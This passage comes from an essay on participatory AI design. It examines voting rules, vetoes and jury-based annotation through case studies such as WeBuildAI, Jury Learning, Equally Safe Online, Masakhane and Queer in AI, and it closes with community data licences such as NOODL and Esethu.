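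Letting such people choose their own group works well for a discussion, but in a weighted vote they could pick the group where their vote would count most. Organisers could ask people to choose before they see the proposal, then publish the result under each voting rule. If the rules produce different winners, organisers should report that the participants disagreed.

### Who writes the ballot

Counting preferences fairly is of limited use to someone who dislikes every option. Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied San Francisco's school assignment system in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* From 2011, families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm designed to satisfy those rankings assigned the places. The school district had hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, but by 2018 it had voted to redesign the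 system.

Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and analysed the district's policy documents. They concluded that the system rested on three doubtful assumptions: that people have fixed preferences, that a ranking captures everything they need, and that satisfying individual preferences is best for the group. Parents formed their rankings by talking to people they knew, and well-off white parents converged on a few schools known as the "best". Families without a car had fewer schools to choose from. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, but parents could not express that in a ranked list. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

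The hypothetical vote in Vienna has the same weakness. A non-binary participant who votes against the standard might want a different standard, or none, or might think the program should ask people what they prefer. All of these count as the same "no". Robertson and Salehi accept that adding up preferences can work where people have fairly equal power and resources. Where they don't, Robertson and Salehi want people to deliberate together and have a say in the system's settings as well as its results.

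Participants can also set the voting rule. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a procedure for dividing a budget among 30 proposed projects, they vote online on how much of the money to allocate by individual votes and how much by shared values. They vote on this before reviewing the projects, which makes it harder to choose a rule to benefit a favourite project. But someone still has to decide how to count the vote about the rule, so this reduces the organisers' power without removing it.

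### Consensus through anonymous rounds

In a *Delphi study*, a panel tries to reach agreement without meeting. Its members answer a questionnaire anonymously, the researchers send back a summary with new questions, and the members reconsider their answers. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior employee can contradict a senior one, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment.

*Participatory Design with Domain Experts* (Wilson, Brazier and colleagues, 2024) used this method to plan a chatbot for Scotland's publicly funded careers service, to help young people navigate careers information. The panel were careers staff with an average of 15 years' experience. In the first round, held before ChatGPT launched, 23 of them commented on four short stories about young people using imaginary chatbots. The researchers picked 50 quotations from the comments and asked the panel how far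 they agreed with each. They then drafted 16 requirements, which the 20 remaining panellists accepted or rejected in the third and final round.

A requirement passed if no more than one person rejected it and nobody's comments raised a serious objection. Ten of the 16 requirements passed. All 16 would have passed under majority voting, including one that split the panel 11 to 9. Under that requirement, if a young person needed more help than the chatbot could give but kept talking after it had suggested an adviser, the chatbot would repeat where to find help and end the conversation, even if the young person resented it.

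The rule therefore let any two members hold up a requirement, and the comments helped the researchers see why they objected. Two people rejected a statement that the chatbot should add to existing services, not replace them. The researchers traced the objections to ambiguous wording, which they planned to revise. Looking back in *Participatory Design for Positive Impact*, Wilson, Howcroft and colleagues (2025) explain that consensus here means a text that reflects the nuances of the panel's views, rather than a majority or unanimity.

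The researchers still had a lot of control, because they chose the quotations, wrote the requirements and set the threshold. They also relied on participants staying to the end. Only three of the 23 dropped out, which Wilson and colleagues take as a sign that the study was not intrusive. But the threshold was strict, and four of the ten successful requirements already had one opponent, so a single objection from someone who had left could have blocked any of those four.

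The larger gap is that the panel included no young people. The researchers thought young people were unlikely to know enough about the service's aims, and planned to work with them later. An undated project poster by Wilson mentions a plan to compare staff and young people's feedback on chatbot conversations. If the two conflict, the staff's earlier consensus will be a poor reason to overrule the people the chatbot is for. On some questions, a young person should not have to persuade anyone. The panel agreed, 19 to 1, that the chatbot should tailor its answers using only non-sensitive information. If the service later wanted to store sensitive details about someone, that person's refusal should be enough to stop it.

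### A vote among models

Rounds of questionnaires are too slow for a charity that must place food before it spoils. 412 Food Rescue, in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day, one employee might have to place more than 100 donations. Staff often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

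*WeBuildAI* (Lee, 2019) describes a year-long project to build a program that recommends recipients for a charity's donations. The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and members of recipient organisations. For each participant, the researchers trained a small voting model on 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, described by facts such as travel time and local poverty. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared their rules with their trained model, ten preferred the model.

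For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings using the *Borda rule*. If there are *m* options, a voter's *k*th choice earns *m* − *k* points. In Lee's example, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option b gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, a gets 2 + 0 = 2, and c gets 0 + 1 = 1. Option b wins because neither voter puts it last.

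The participants helped set the weights, and all but one thought these should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Most put the staff first because the staff knew the whole operation, giving knowledge of the system priority over dependence on it. Only three employees took part, so each had about 15% of the vote, while each of the six donors had about 2%.

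The people who depended most on the food had no vote. Lee explains that those who eat it usually do not know how it reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, though the researchers hoped to include the people themselves later. Because they were absent, it is unsurprising that nobody argued for giving them half the weight.

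One volunteer was unhappy that the staff's models paid too little attention to poverty, income and access to fresh food. She still thought the program was fair, because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less. Her model continues to vote on every donation. The employee who makes the final choice can see how each group ranked a recipient on average, and one employee said she might use this to break ties. The Borda rule does not record how strongly someone objects, because an option ranked last earns no points whether the voter finds it slightly worse than the rest or intolerable.

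The researchers tested the program on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the staff had and sent more to poorer areas, while the median journey fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. They compared it only with the staff's choices and random ones, so the test cannot show whether other weights would have done better.

A vote suits this kind of decision. Somebody has to receive the food, and a group that loses on one donation may win on the next. If any participant could veto a delivery, the food might go to waste. A veto would make more sense for decisions about what information the models use. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might suggest the race, gender or age of the people served and so lead to prejudice. If the charity wanted to add such details later, the people those details describe should be able to refuse.

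### Keeping disagreement in the data

In Fazelpour and Fleisher's example, a Black annotator recognised the stereotype in "Strong Black Woman". A majority vote among annotators would discard her label. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) kept this kind of dissent by training a program on individual annotators' labels instead of the majority's. Their dataset contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators. Annotators disagreed 36% of the time about whether a comment was toxic.

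The program learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that none of them has seen. A developer then sets the make-up of a jury, usually of twelve, by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The program picks annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this for 100 different juries of the same make-up and returns the median result. In predicting Black annotators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier was off by 1.12 on average and the new program by 0.65.

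Gordon and colleagues tested whether the choice of jury mattered by asking 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. They analysed the choices of 16. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times. On average, these juries reversed 14% of the standard classifier's decisions, particularly on comments the annotators had disagreed about. This is good evidence that the choice of jury affects what a platform removes, but it doesn't show that the new decisions were better, since people disagree about what a better decision would be.

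Whoever picks the jury decides whose views count, a choice that majority voting used to hide. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They recommend publishing the make-up of the jury so that people can challenge it. On the forum, the disabled members' association could negotiate for six of the twelve seats whenever a message contains "crip". The developers could also use a feature that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which would show members how close the decision was.

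A dissenting juror can still lose. If the Black annotator has one seat in five, the developer can still see her view, but it may not change the result. She also can't persuade the others, because the jurors never meet and the program only predicts their opinions. If any one juror could veto a comment, the forum would lose many harmless messages, because annotators disagree so often. However, annotators do have a strong claim to a veto over the use of their own data. Jury selection may rely on private facts such as sexual orientation, and Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might be able to recover them.

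More recent work keeps whole models separate, as well as labels. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), different stakeholders contribute the components of a larger system. The researchers suggest that these components could vote on decisions by the Borda rule, as in WeBuildAI, but they assembled and ran their own systems centrally. They also raise the possibility of weighting votes by how much each component contributes. That would favour groups with plenty of data and technical skill, who may not have the most to lose.

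### Leaving the choice to users

Disagreement matters less if each person can have a different result, as with the translation plug-in Fairslator. Caselli and colleagues call users' continuing changes to a finished product "design-after-design". Developers still have some control, because they choose the options and the default. But someone with an unpopular view can act on it without first convincing a majority, if the option they want is available.

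Each forum member could decide whether to see messages containing "crip". The man who had the word shouted at him at school could hide them, and the friends who joke with it could keep using it. This would work better than a vote because each choice mainly affects the person who makes it. But it would not protect someone whose address is posted, since hiding the message from that person would leave it visible to others who might go to their home.

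Translations that describe someone other than the user raise the same problem. If a non-binary employee has asked for a particular form, their request should override the user's choice and any standard agreed at a workshop. The employee should have this veto because the decision concerns how others refer to them, and respecting it places little burden on everyone else.

A veto over the standard itself would be riskier. If the queer and non-binary participants in Vienna could block every proposal they disliked, translation programs might keep using the masculine, the option that suits these participants least. Vetoes protect whatever is already in place, so they work best against something new that could do serious harm, and badly where people need a remedy. Caselli and colleagues' demand that researchers accept a community's refusal to collaborate is easiest to defend when a new project could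 do serious harm. Even then, the community has to decide how to refuse. In the invented vote, four of the five queer and non-binary participants opposed the standard and one wanted it, so a group veto would have overruled a member of the group it was meant to protect.

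## What holds up long partnerships?

Delays can use up a group's time before there is anything to decide, even if its members have agreed on how to settle disagreements. Published papers often leave these delays out, but Wilson and colleagues described them candidly when they looked back on three Scottish projects, including the careers study that used anonymous rounds of questionnaires. The slowest project was Equally Safe Online, in which computer scientists and social scientists worked with charities on online gender-based violence, meaning abuse directed at people because of their gender.

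### Equally Safe Online

The researchers, from Heriot-Watt University and the University of Edinburgh, wanted to build a program that detects abusive posts and suggests *counterspeech*, meaning replies that challenge the abuse or support its target. They developed the proposal with three charities: EmilyTest, Glitch and End Violence Against Women. The work began with a taxonomy of types of abuse, which would serve as the annotation scheme. In workshops, charity staff discussed the abuse they encountered and worked out categories for it. Ten more organisations from Scotland and the rest of the UK joined later, including a Muslim women's centre and a men's advice line.

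After two years, the project had no completed datasets or experiments. The charities were short of staff and money, and postponed or cancelled sessions when other work became urgent. This made it hard to keep developing ideas with the same people, so some sessions felt more like consultation than collaboration. The researchers admit that they began without a clear idea of what participatory design would involve. They had settled much of the topic and scope before they really engaged with the charities, and had not considered giving them a say in anything beyond the annotation scheme and the datasets.

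Wilson and colleagues still consider the taxonomy a gain, because participants drove its content. In an earlier project on abuse, researchers had based the annotation scheme entirely on previous NLP work. The charities knew about kinds of abuse that such a scheme could easily miss. In a 2025 submission to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Equally Safe Online gave an example from Amina, the Muslim women's centre. A man might post a photograph of his former partner without her head covering. Moderators often fail to recognise this as gender-based violence, and a classifier built to detect insults would miss it too.

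Another gain came from asking people how they would reply to abuse. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with five of the charities, one of which sent young survivors. Before choosing a reply, participants wanted to know when the post had appeared, how many people had seen it and how many followers its writer had. Replying to an old post could bring it new attention. Some participants would use sarcasm against a writer with a large following but a kinder tone with a teenager at risk of radicalisation. The researchers also reviewed 74 NLP studies of counterspeech and found that the datasets lacked this kind of information. About 43% of the resources did not specify the target of the abuse.

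The project has since acted on this advice. According to Equally Safe Online's *Young People vs. Gender-Based Violence*, the team collected more than 7,000 posts along with the surrounding conversations, details of who wrote the posts, and how many likes, reposts and replies they received. In workshops, 24 people aged 13 to 20 suggested phrases to search for, and their discussions led the team to collect images, memes and emojis as well as text. The young people's experience also matched the taxonomy that adults had designed. In the team's experiments, AI-generated replies were more persuasive and educational than replies written by people when they combined several strategies, such as facts and humour, or took account of the type of abuse. The report is meant for general readers and gives no figures for this result.

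The project ended in November 2025 and, despite its slow start, produced data and experiments. It is harder to say how much the charities improved the results. Wilson and colleagues compared their three projects with what they thought conventional projects would have produced, and took participants' continued willingness to engage as a sign that they valued the work.

A partner may be content with a project that did not meet the need it set out to meet. In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from non-profits, government services and other organisations about 14 AI projects. Many had hoped for a working tool. When they did not get one, they lowered their expectations and came to value what they had learned, or the publicity.

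### A smaller project in Gaelic

Another project that Wilson and colleagues describe went more smoothly. It was a first step towards museum chatbots that speak Scottish Gaelic. The National Museum of Scotland helped the researchers identify exhibits that might interest Gaelic speakers. Pairs of speakers then discussed the exhibits in typed conversations, with one playing a guide and the other a visitor. They received a small payment and could take credit for their contribution. The team published a paper on the resulting dataset in 2023.

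Museum exhibits are much less likely than abusive posts to distress anyone, and individual speakers could take part without waiting for an overstretched charity to find time. The researchers also gave participants less to decide. The speakers supplied conversations and some comments on the task but did not choose it. A Gaelic-speaking community had one representative with more influence, an ethnologist on the research team who helped write the funding proposal and design the study.

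The project team found fewer speakers than it had hoped, and had to fix faults in its software and change how it scheduled conversations. It then decided not to ask for more of the speakers' time until it had a chatbot for them to test. This seems sensible, because people can tire of a partnership if they attend meetings but never see anything new.

Equally Safe Online could not simply have copied this approach, because Wilson and colleagues thought that such a sensitive subject required relationships with established organisations, whereas the Gaelic team could advertise for individuals. Still, the comparison suggests that researchers with a small grant should consider asking for a limited contribution and describing it honestly, instead of promising a collaboration they cannot sustain.

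### Plans written before the partners meet

Funders usually want a detailed plan long before researchers start working with a community. Suppose the developers of the invented forum's filter have promised a funder an annotation scheme within a year. If disabled members then say that they need a better complaints procedure, the developers must renegotiate the grant or carry on with a scheme the members did not ask for. Wilson and colleagues point out that researchers can avoid the risk of a refusal by leaving the community out of the plan. Academic funding is also slow to arrive, so partners who agreed to help may no longer be available when the work begins.

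Some funders choose the problem themselves. One person Lin and colleagues interviewed had helped submit several ideas to a technology company's grant programme. The company picked one that was not the organisation's priority and provided a student research team for three months. The students' model led to a publication but was never put into use. Another interviewee, who worked on a platform for sharing humanitarian data, described the temptation to include everything the funder wanted to see, even if nobody in the field wanted it in that form.

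A project in Seattle shows what partners can change while the plan is still open. A 2017 city law required officials to publish a list of the city's surveillance technologies and reports on their effects, but the staff who carried out the law did not consider any of these technologies algorithmic, even those that included facial recognition. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes work with a civil rights organisation and two groups from its network to help people question such systems. The project produced a flowchart for recognising an algorithm, a list of questions about possible harms and an online demonstration of facial recognition.

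The researchers first planned a tool for policymakers. They published a dated record of how the plan changed in 2019:

| Date | What the researchers heard | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Partners wanted to be involved throughout, as well as in panels near the end | They made the whole project participatory |
| June | The civil rights organisation explained how it campaigned | They designed the toolkit mainly for community organisers and activists |
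| June | Community groups discussed what would support their work | They concentrated on the period when the public can comment on a technology |
| July | Groups wanted a less technical toolkit | They added questions about use, such as whether operators learn how accurate a system is |
| August | Panels from communities harmed by surveillance found the toolkit hard to use | They shortened it and put more emphasis on harm |

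These changes were possible partly because the researchers had begun talking to the civil rights organisation in May 2018, nine months before it formally joined. The community partners shaped the project, but so did a data science institute, which encouraged the team to add a technical component that would suit its students' learning goals. That component became the online demonstration.

The demonstration compared photographs of celebrities to show how a facial recognition system's results varied with skin tone. Katell and colleagues worried that users would conclude that the system only needed to be more accurate, when a perfectly accurate one could make surveillance worse, so they decided to add case studies and quotations from stakeholders who shared this concern. *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity* (Katell et al., 2020) includes this problem among its main lessons,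 along with the findings that many useful measures are not technical and that community organisations get the most value from materials made for their own area. A funder who wants a new technology that works everywhere could be hard to convince of those last two lessons.

Wilson and colleagues advise researchers to talk to the people concerned, even informally, before finalising their objectives, and to include extra time and money in the proposal. Lin and colleagues want funders to offer longer grants and let community organisations help design the funding programmes. They also cite two projects that worked around the usual funding system. The researchers behind Data Against Feminicide chose not to apply for large grants early on so that they could build relationships first. Sheena Erete and colleagues applied jointly with a community partner to funders outside academia, so the project had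 no official leader and did not have to publish in academic venues.

The Seattle record is good evidence that early, repeated conversations can change a project. The alternative funding arrangements show that such freedom is possible, but a doctoral student who needs a salary may be unable to turn down a large grant.

### Publication and careers

Researchers and their partners also need different things from a project. A staff member at an international organisation told Lin and colleagues that university labs "finish the paper, and that's it". An interviewee from an Indigenous language organisation wanted to know how many people in the community were using the language model the organisation had built with a university. The partnership produced publications, but the community did not adopt the model.

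The researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed described the same pressure. Several needed a technical contribution for their careers, and one asked how much time to spend on socially useful projects that might not draw on their technical expertise. That interviewee suggested that researchers who want to do some good but cannot take on the work of a partnership contribute to open-source projects instead. I think this is more honest than recruiting a charity for a project whose main purpose is a paper.

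Researchers can also keep publishing without any partners. In the review by Dinkar and colleagues, nearly half the counterspeech resources used existing datasets. About two-thirds of these relied on one family of datasets, which charity workers had helped to create from 2019 onwards. Later researchers added automatically generated material or annotations by academics and crowdworkers. One team said it used crowdworkers because it lacked direct access to charity staff. Reuse saves charities from answering the same questions repeatedly, but it leaves researchers working with advice that may be out of date.

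Equally Safe Online suggests that one way to reduce the conflict is to give both researchers and charities something from the work before any software is ready. Its researchers published their focus groups, review and reflections on the process while the data work was unfinished. The charities were more interested in influencing policy, and the project used what it had learned from them to advise Ofcom.

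An interviewee in Kim and colleagues' study proposed that senior academics maintain relationships with several non-profits and find problems small enough for a student to tackle. A long relationship could then lead to several papers, and the non-profit would not have to start again each time a student left. The non-profit would still depend heavily on the senior academic, who might also move.

### Ethics review and payment

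To protect participants, ethics committees normally approve a particular procedure before a study begins, but participatory researchers expect their procedures to change. Each new group or activity may need another application. The resulting delays were partly why one of Kim and colleagues' interviewees left out a relevant group.

Partners may need approvals too. Lin and colleagues spoke to someone whose organisation was working on a way to detect child malnutrition from images. The organisation had already gone through a slow and expensive process to get government and health-sector permission to collect the data.

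Adapting a procedure that others have already tested may help. The University of Edinburgh's *Equally Safe Online* reports that the researchers based their workshops on an ethics and participation framework that young survivors had helped develop over 25 years of projects. This gave them a better starting point than an ordinary consent form, though there is no evidence that it shortened the review.

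Payment for partners is easy to underestimate because much of their work happens outside meetings. One organisation in Lin and colleagues' study measured grass at about a thousand points to train a model of grassland quality. Staff at other organisations cleaned data, wrote funding applications and persuaded suspicious families to share their phone numbers with a health programme. An interviewee told Kim and colleagues that a budget should cover participants, the organisation's staff and any extra coordination work.

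The published accounts of Equally Safe Online differ slightly on payment. Wilson and colleagues describe the three original partners' involvement as payment in kind, meaning that they contributed their time, while the other organisations received money. Dinkar and colleagues write that they compensated the charities in their focus groups at a rate they had discussed with their contacts. Two of those charities, Glitch and End Violence Against Women, were original partners. The accounts may refer to different sessions, but future projects should state who received money and for what. A contribution in kind can look generous in a grant application, but it can leave a small charity without staff to answer its helpline.

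None of these projects compared paid partners with unpaid ones, so they cannot show how much payment reduces cancellations. Payment would at least let a charity hire cover for staff who take part. That will not always be enough, because a specialist in online abuse may be the only person in the organisation who can do either their usual work or the research.

### Working with distressing material

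People who help design an abuse classifier usually have to look at abusive content. Some of the participants in Equally Safe Online had experienced gender-based violence themselves, and others supported victims every day. The researchers briefed them before each session and limited their exposure to harmful content as far as possible.

Equally Safe Online took further precautions with young people. Three local Rape Crisis groups took part, and specialist youth workers and teachers supported the workshops. In one activity, "tweet detective", participants looked for clues that a post was abusive. The project also had an artist, Ailie Rutherford, run four trial workshops in online, in-person and hybrid formats to explore ways for survivors to discuss their experiences.

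Five of the 24 young people returned for a day-long workshop to create the project's public report, with two support workers present. They said they liked that the process was educational and hoped young people would continue to help researchers. This is encouraging, but anyone who found the earlier workshops upsetting would have been less likely to return. Researchers could learn more by asking everyone, including those who dropped out, how they felt a few days later.

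Careful preparation also slows a project down, because each session needs both a support worker and participants to be free. I think the delay is worth it. Annotators should get the same care, since they may read thousands of abusive posts, while a workshop participant sees a handful.

### Finding words everyone can use

Partners spend much of their time explaining. In Seattle, data scientists wanted the toolkit to describe techniques such as clustering and classification accurately, but these terms easily overwhelmed community organisers. There was also little agreement on what "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision system" meant.

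Katell and colleagues dealt with this by making a new version of the toolkit every week and taking prototypes to the different groups. People could then object to a particular question or diagram without first agreeing on definitions. One of their examples was the automated licence plate reader, which looks like an ordinary camera but has software that reads plates and compares them with a list of wanted vehicles. Some of these devices cannot identify which state issued a plate, so they could confuse a driver from Arizona with one from Pennsylvania. An organiser can ask officials about that mistake without knowing how the software recognises letters.

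In Equally Safe Online, the charities' vocabulary also improved the research. Staff at End Violence Against Women distinguished the "perpetrator", "target" and "bystander" in an incident. The researchers adopted these terms and then noticed that no counterspeech dataset they knew of recorded which of the three a reply addressed. A good reply might shut down the perpetrator, support the target and explain to bystanders why the post is harmful. A program cannot learn when to pursue each of these aims from a dataset that does not separate them.

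Vague terms such as "expert" can also hide how little participation there has been. Dinkar and colleagues found that some papers used the word for charity workers with experience of answering hate speech, while others used it for academics in computing or linguistics. A reader told only that "experts" had checked the data would not know whether anyone outside a university had seen it.

The changes to the toolkit and the taxonomy are fairly strong signs that this work is useful, but it takes a long time. Katell and colleagues expected that lawyers, technologists and people harmed by these systems would need many years to fully understand one another, far longer than a three-month grant lasts.

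### After the researchers leave

Even a finished tool may not stay in use. Three of the five researchers interviewed by Kim and colleagues said partners were no longer using the algorithms built for them. In some cases the project had ended and the researchers had moved to other universities. In others the non-profit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. One collaboration broke down just before deployment, although the non-profit's chief executive had been enthusiastic at the start. The researcher thought the non-profit's staff should have attended many more meetings, including technical ones, but an overstretched non-profit could not do that without more money or time.

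Some partners benefited in other ways, such as gaining funding or adopting better methods of collecting data. Those benefits matter, but they do not replace a tool the partner was relying on.

Only two of the 14 projects in Lin and colleagues' study reached deployment. One produced a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, and the other produced a platform that government agencies use to detect misinformation during elections. In both cases, the community organisation began with a specific need, helped to lead the project and arranged training for its staff. The farmers' organisation could therefore keep the chatbot running after its university partner left. The election project used a simple statistical model that did not require highly trained analysts.

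Lin and colleagues recommend this kind of shared leadership, and their results offer some support for it. Both deployed tools came from the seven projects in which the interviewee had initiated the work on the organisation's behalf. The other five of those projects had not reached deployment, so starting with the organisation's own need is not enough. Some of the projects were still running, and two successes are too few to show which of their shared features mattered most.

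Equally Safe Online now faces the same test. With a nine-month grant, researchers at Heriot-Watt have been developing a browser tool that detects gender-based violence in a user's feed on the social media site X. According to Equally Safe Online's *Support Buddy*, users choose in advance from a menu of actions designed with the project's expert partners, such as blocking the sender or helping the user get support. The team planned to release a first version through its partners' networks in spring 2026 and hoped it would attract further funding. The tool will need regular updates because abusers change their wording to avoid detection, and the charities had little time to spare even before there was software to maintain.

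## What changes when the affected community runs the research?

A community that runs the research itself depends less on a university to keep its software working, but it has to find the skills, money and computing power that a university would have provided. Masakhane, a network for African languages, has tried running research this way on a large scale. So has Queer in AI, which queer AI researchers set up to change their own field.

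### Masakhane's open roles

Masakhane translates its isiZulu name as roughly "We build together". The network grew out of demand at Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school, for translation programs in "low-resourced" languages, meaning those with little digital material to train on. In May 2020, Wikipedia had 1,487 articles in Igbo, which has about 27 million speakers, and none in Luo, which has 4.2 million. The network's founding paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), linked this gap to a shortage of researchers from the places where people speak these languages. Of 2,695 affiliations at the five major NLP conferences in 2018, five were African.

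Building a translation system takes people to write texts, translate them, choose which to use, train the model and judge its output. Nekoto and colleagues found that earlier projects on low-resourced languages often lacked some of these people, or kept them apart. Masakhane therefore set no entry requirements and gave nobody a fixed role. Someone might join because they wanted school materials in their own language, follow a tutorial on training a model, and end up building one. Researchers from other continents also joined, sharing technical skills and learning from African members about the languages and their speakers.

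Members worked together on GitHub and Slack and in weekly video meetings. They voted on the agendas and published the notes so that anyone who missed a meeting could keep up. Contributors chose the languages for their own translation models. The paper's author list begins with ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", which represents the whole community.

Within about a year, the network had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 *benchmarks*, here meaning trained models with published test scores. These covered translation from English into 39 African languages, from French into two more, and from three African languages into English.

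Eleven members then checked translations in nine languages, often with help from family or friends. In ten days they corrected more than 700 sentences from TED talks and a COVID-19 survey. For many of these languages, nobody had published a human evaluation of machine translation before. The automatic scores, which came from religious texts like those used in training, had usually overstated the quality. On BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference version, the Igbo model scored 35 on religious texts but only 12 against the corrected survey. The Yoruba model, trained on about as much text, rose from 39 to 86. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to Igbo's many dialects, which the model mixed, while the evaluator had to pick one. But most languages had only one evaluator, so part of the gap may reflect how freely each person edited.

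This is good evidence that a volunteer network can do technical research in dozens of languages. Under Delgado and colleagues' definitions, the members owned the work because they chose the questions and did the research. But they were not representative of African language speakers. Most of the 37 who answered a survey in early 2020 were undergraduates, and nobody could take part without internet access. People who might one day rely on the translations, such as a Luo-speaking farmer, had no say in the research unless they joined.

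### From voted agendas to grants

Masakhane has since grown and now helps distribute funding. Ars Electronica's *Masakhane* reports that the network had over 1,000 member researchers by 2023. Its foundation anchors the Masakhane African Languages Hub, a Kenya-based organisation that aims to give one billion Africans locally relevant AI tools by 2029, according to iAfrica. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) reports that a pilot grant programme drew 93 applications in 2025. In 2026 the Hub received more than 800 applications for LINGUA Africa, which it runs with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org.

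The 26 projects that won LINGUA Africa grants cover more than 50 languages, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, and 21 of the organisations behind them list an African base. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) highlights a college building Tanzania's first substantial sign language dataset and a Nigerian group whose models are meant to recognise four dialects of Hausa instead of one standard version. Projects could apply for up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits.

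Volunteers could not have raised such sums themselves, but the funding changes who makes the decisions. In 2020, members voted on agendas and picked their own languages. Applicants to LINGUA Africa still propose their own projects, but the Hub and its funders choose among them. The network also continues its volunteer work, and in May 2026 it asked annotators and students to try out an open annotation platform before its release (Masakhane, 2026).

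### Queer in AI

Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Queer In AI*, describe an organisation they help run. It began with an informal meeting at an AI conference in 2017 and had about 870 members by the time they wrote. For its first two years it had a president and officers. The organisers gave up this structure because they thought no person or small group could represent such varied people, and because prominent queer activists often face harassment. Any member could then help organise by joining a chat channel. Only four of the 49 active channels were private, and those dealt with personal information.

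Several campaigns grew out of these public discussions. Complaints about how conferences asked for people's gender led to a guide for conference organisers. Members also pressed publishers to let authors change their names on old papers, so that citations would not reveal a transgender researcher's former name. They built a program that finds outdated names in a paper's references, and the main NLP association added it to its publication system. The organisation also gave 160 people a total of about $128,000 towards graduate school application costs. Of the 46 recipients who answered a survey, 40% said the money had saved them from skipping groceries or bills.

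These achievements mostly changed how institutions treat queer researchers. Their effect on AI systems that misgender people is indirect and much harder to trace. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the conference guide had modest uptake.

They also report that hierarchy persisted after the group removed its officers. Experienced organisers still had considerable power, which newcomers could find hard to see. Taking part required English, internet access and free time, and meetings often suited members in Europe and America better than those in Asia. Organisers described exhaustion and anxiety, which especially affected disabled and neurodivergent members.

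Funding caused Queer in AI the most difficulty. Corporate sponsors supplied $78,000 of its roughly $97,000 income in 2022, although its organisers accuse some large technology companies of complicity in oppression. In 2021 Queer in AI and a sister group, Black in AI, jointly dropped Google as a sponsor. Queer in AI could afford to lose the $20,000 a year this cost it, but it could hardly afford to refuse all its sponsors.

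Queer in AI runs its own affairs, but this did not give it a mandate to speak for everyone. When organisers of a 2022 conference in Abu Dhabi asked it to approve safety measures, it declined, partly because approval would have meant speaking for the entire queer community.

### When others profit from the data

Companies can directly use what Masakhane's members produce. Suppose volunteers publish a thousand hours of spoken Luo under a licence that lets anyone use it. A start-up in Kenya and a multinational have the same legal right to the recordings, but the multinational has far more computing power. It could train a speech recogniser, sell it to Luo speakers and pay nothing to the people who made the recordings.

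Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, argue that open licences wrongly assume all users have roughly equal means. They describe a project that translated more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but did not release them because it could find no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who created the data. Concern about who benefits can therefore keep useful data from everyone, including other speakers.

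Supporters of *data sovereignty* want communities to govern the data that come from them. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) explain that for Māori this means holding anyone who uses Māori data to Māori standards and laws, not to those of the colonial government. They also defend a community's right to refuse to have its language digitised. A community can exercise that right only before publication, because nobody can recall every copy of a public dataset.

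### Four ways to keep control

Indigenous data specialists published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. The other three replies are licences. The Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship, comes from Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster behind the 300 hours of Māori recordings. African legal scholars and data scientists wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), and Rajab and colleagues wrote the Esethu licence.

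| Reply | Who may use the data | On what terms | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | Whoever the community allows | Use should benefit the community and respect its authority | Funders, archives or journals can make the principles a condition |
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Organisations the guardians approve | They respect Māori values, keep to what contributors consented to, and pass benefits back to Māori | The guardians hold the data and can refuse access |
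| NOODL | Anyone, under two sets of terms | Free for users in Africa and other developing countries; users elsewhere share benefits | The licensor can claim a breach after finding one |
| Esethu licence | Researchers anywhere, and companies that sign an agreement | Free for non-commercial use; companies pay unless they are African | The commercial contract |

The CARE principles describe whose authority researchers should respect, but they have no legal force of their own, so a company that ignores them breaks no contract. The Kaitiakitanga licence gives the firmest control because outsiders have to ask before they receive a copy. But it needs a guardian whom speakers accept and who has time to consider each request. Finding one may be difficult for a language like Hausa, because a colonial border divided its speakers between Nigeria and Niger.

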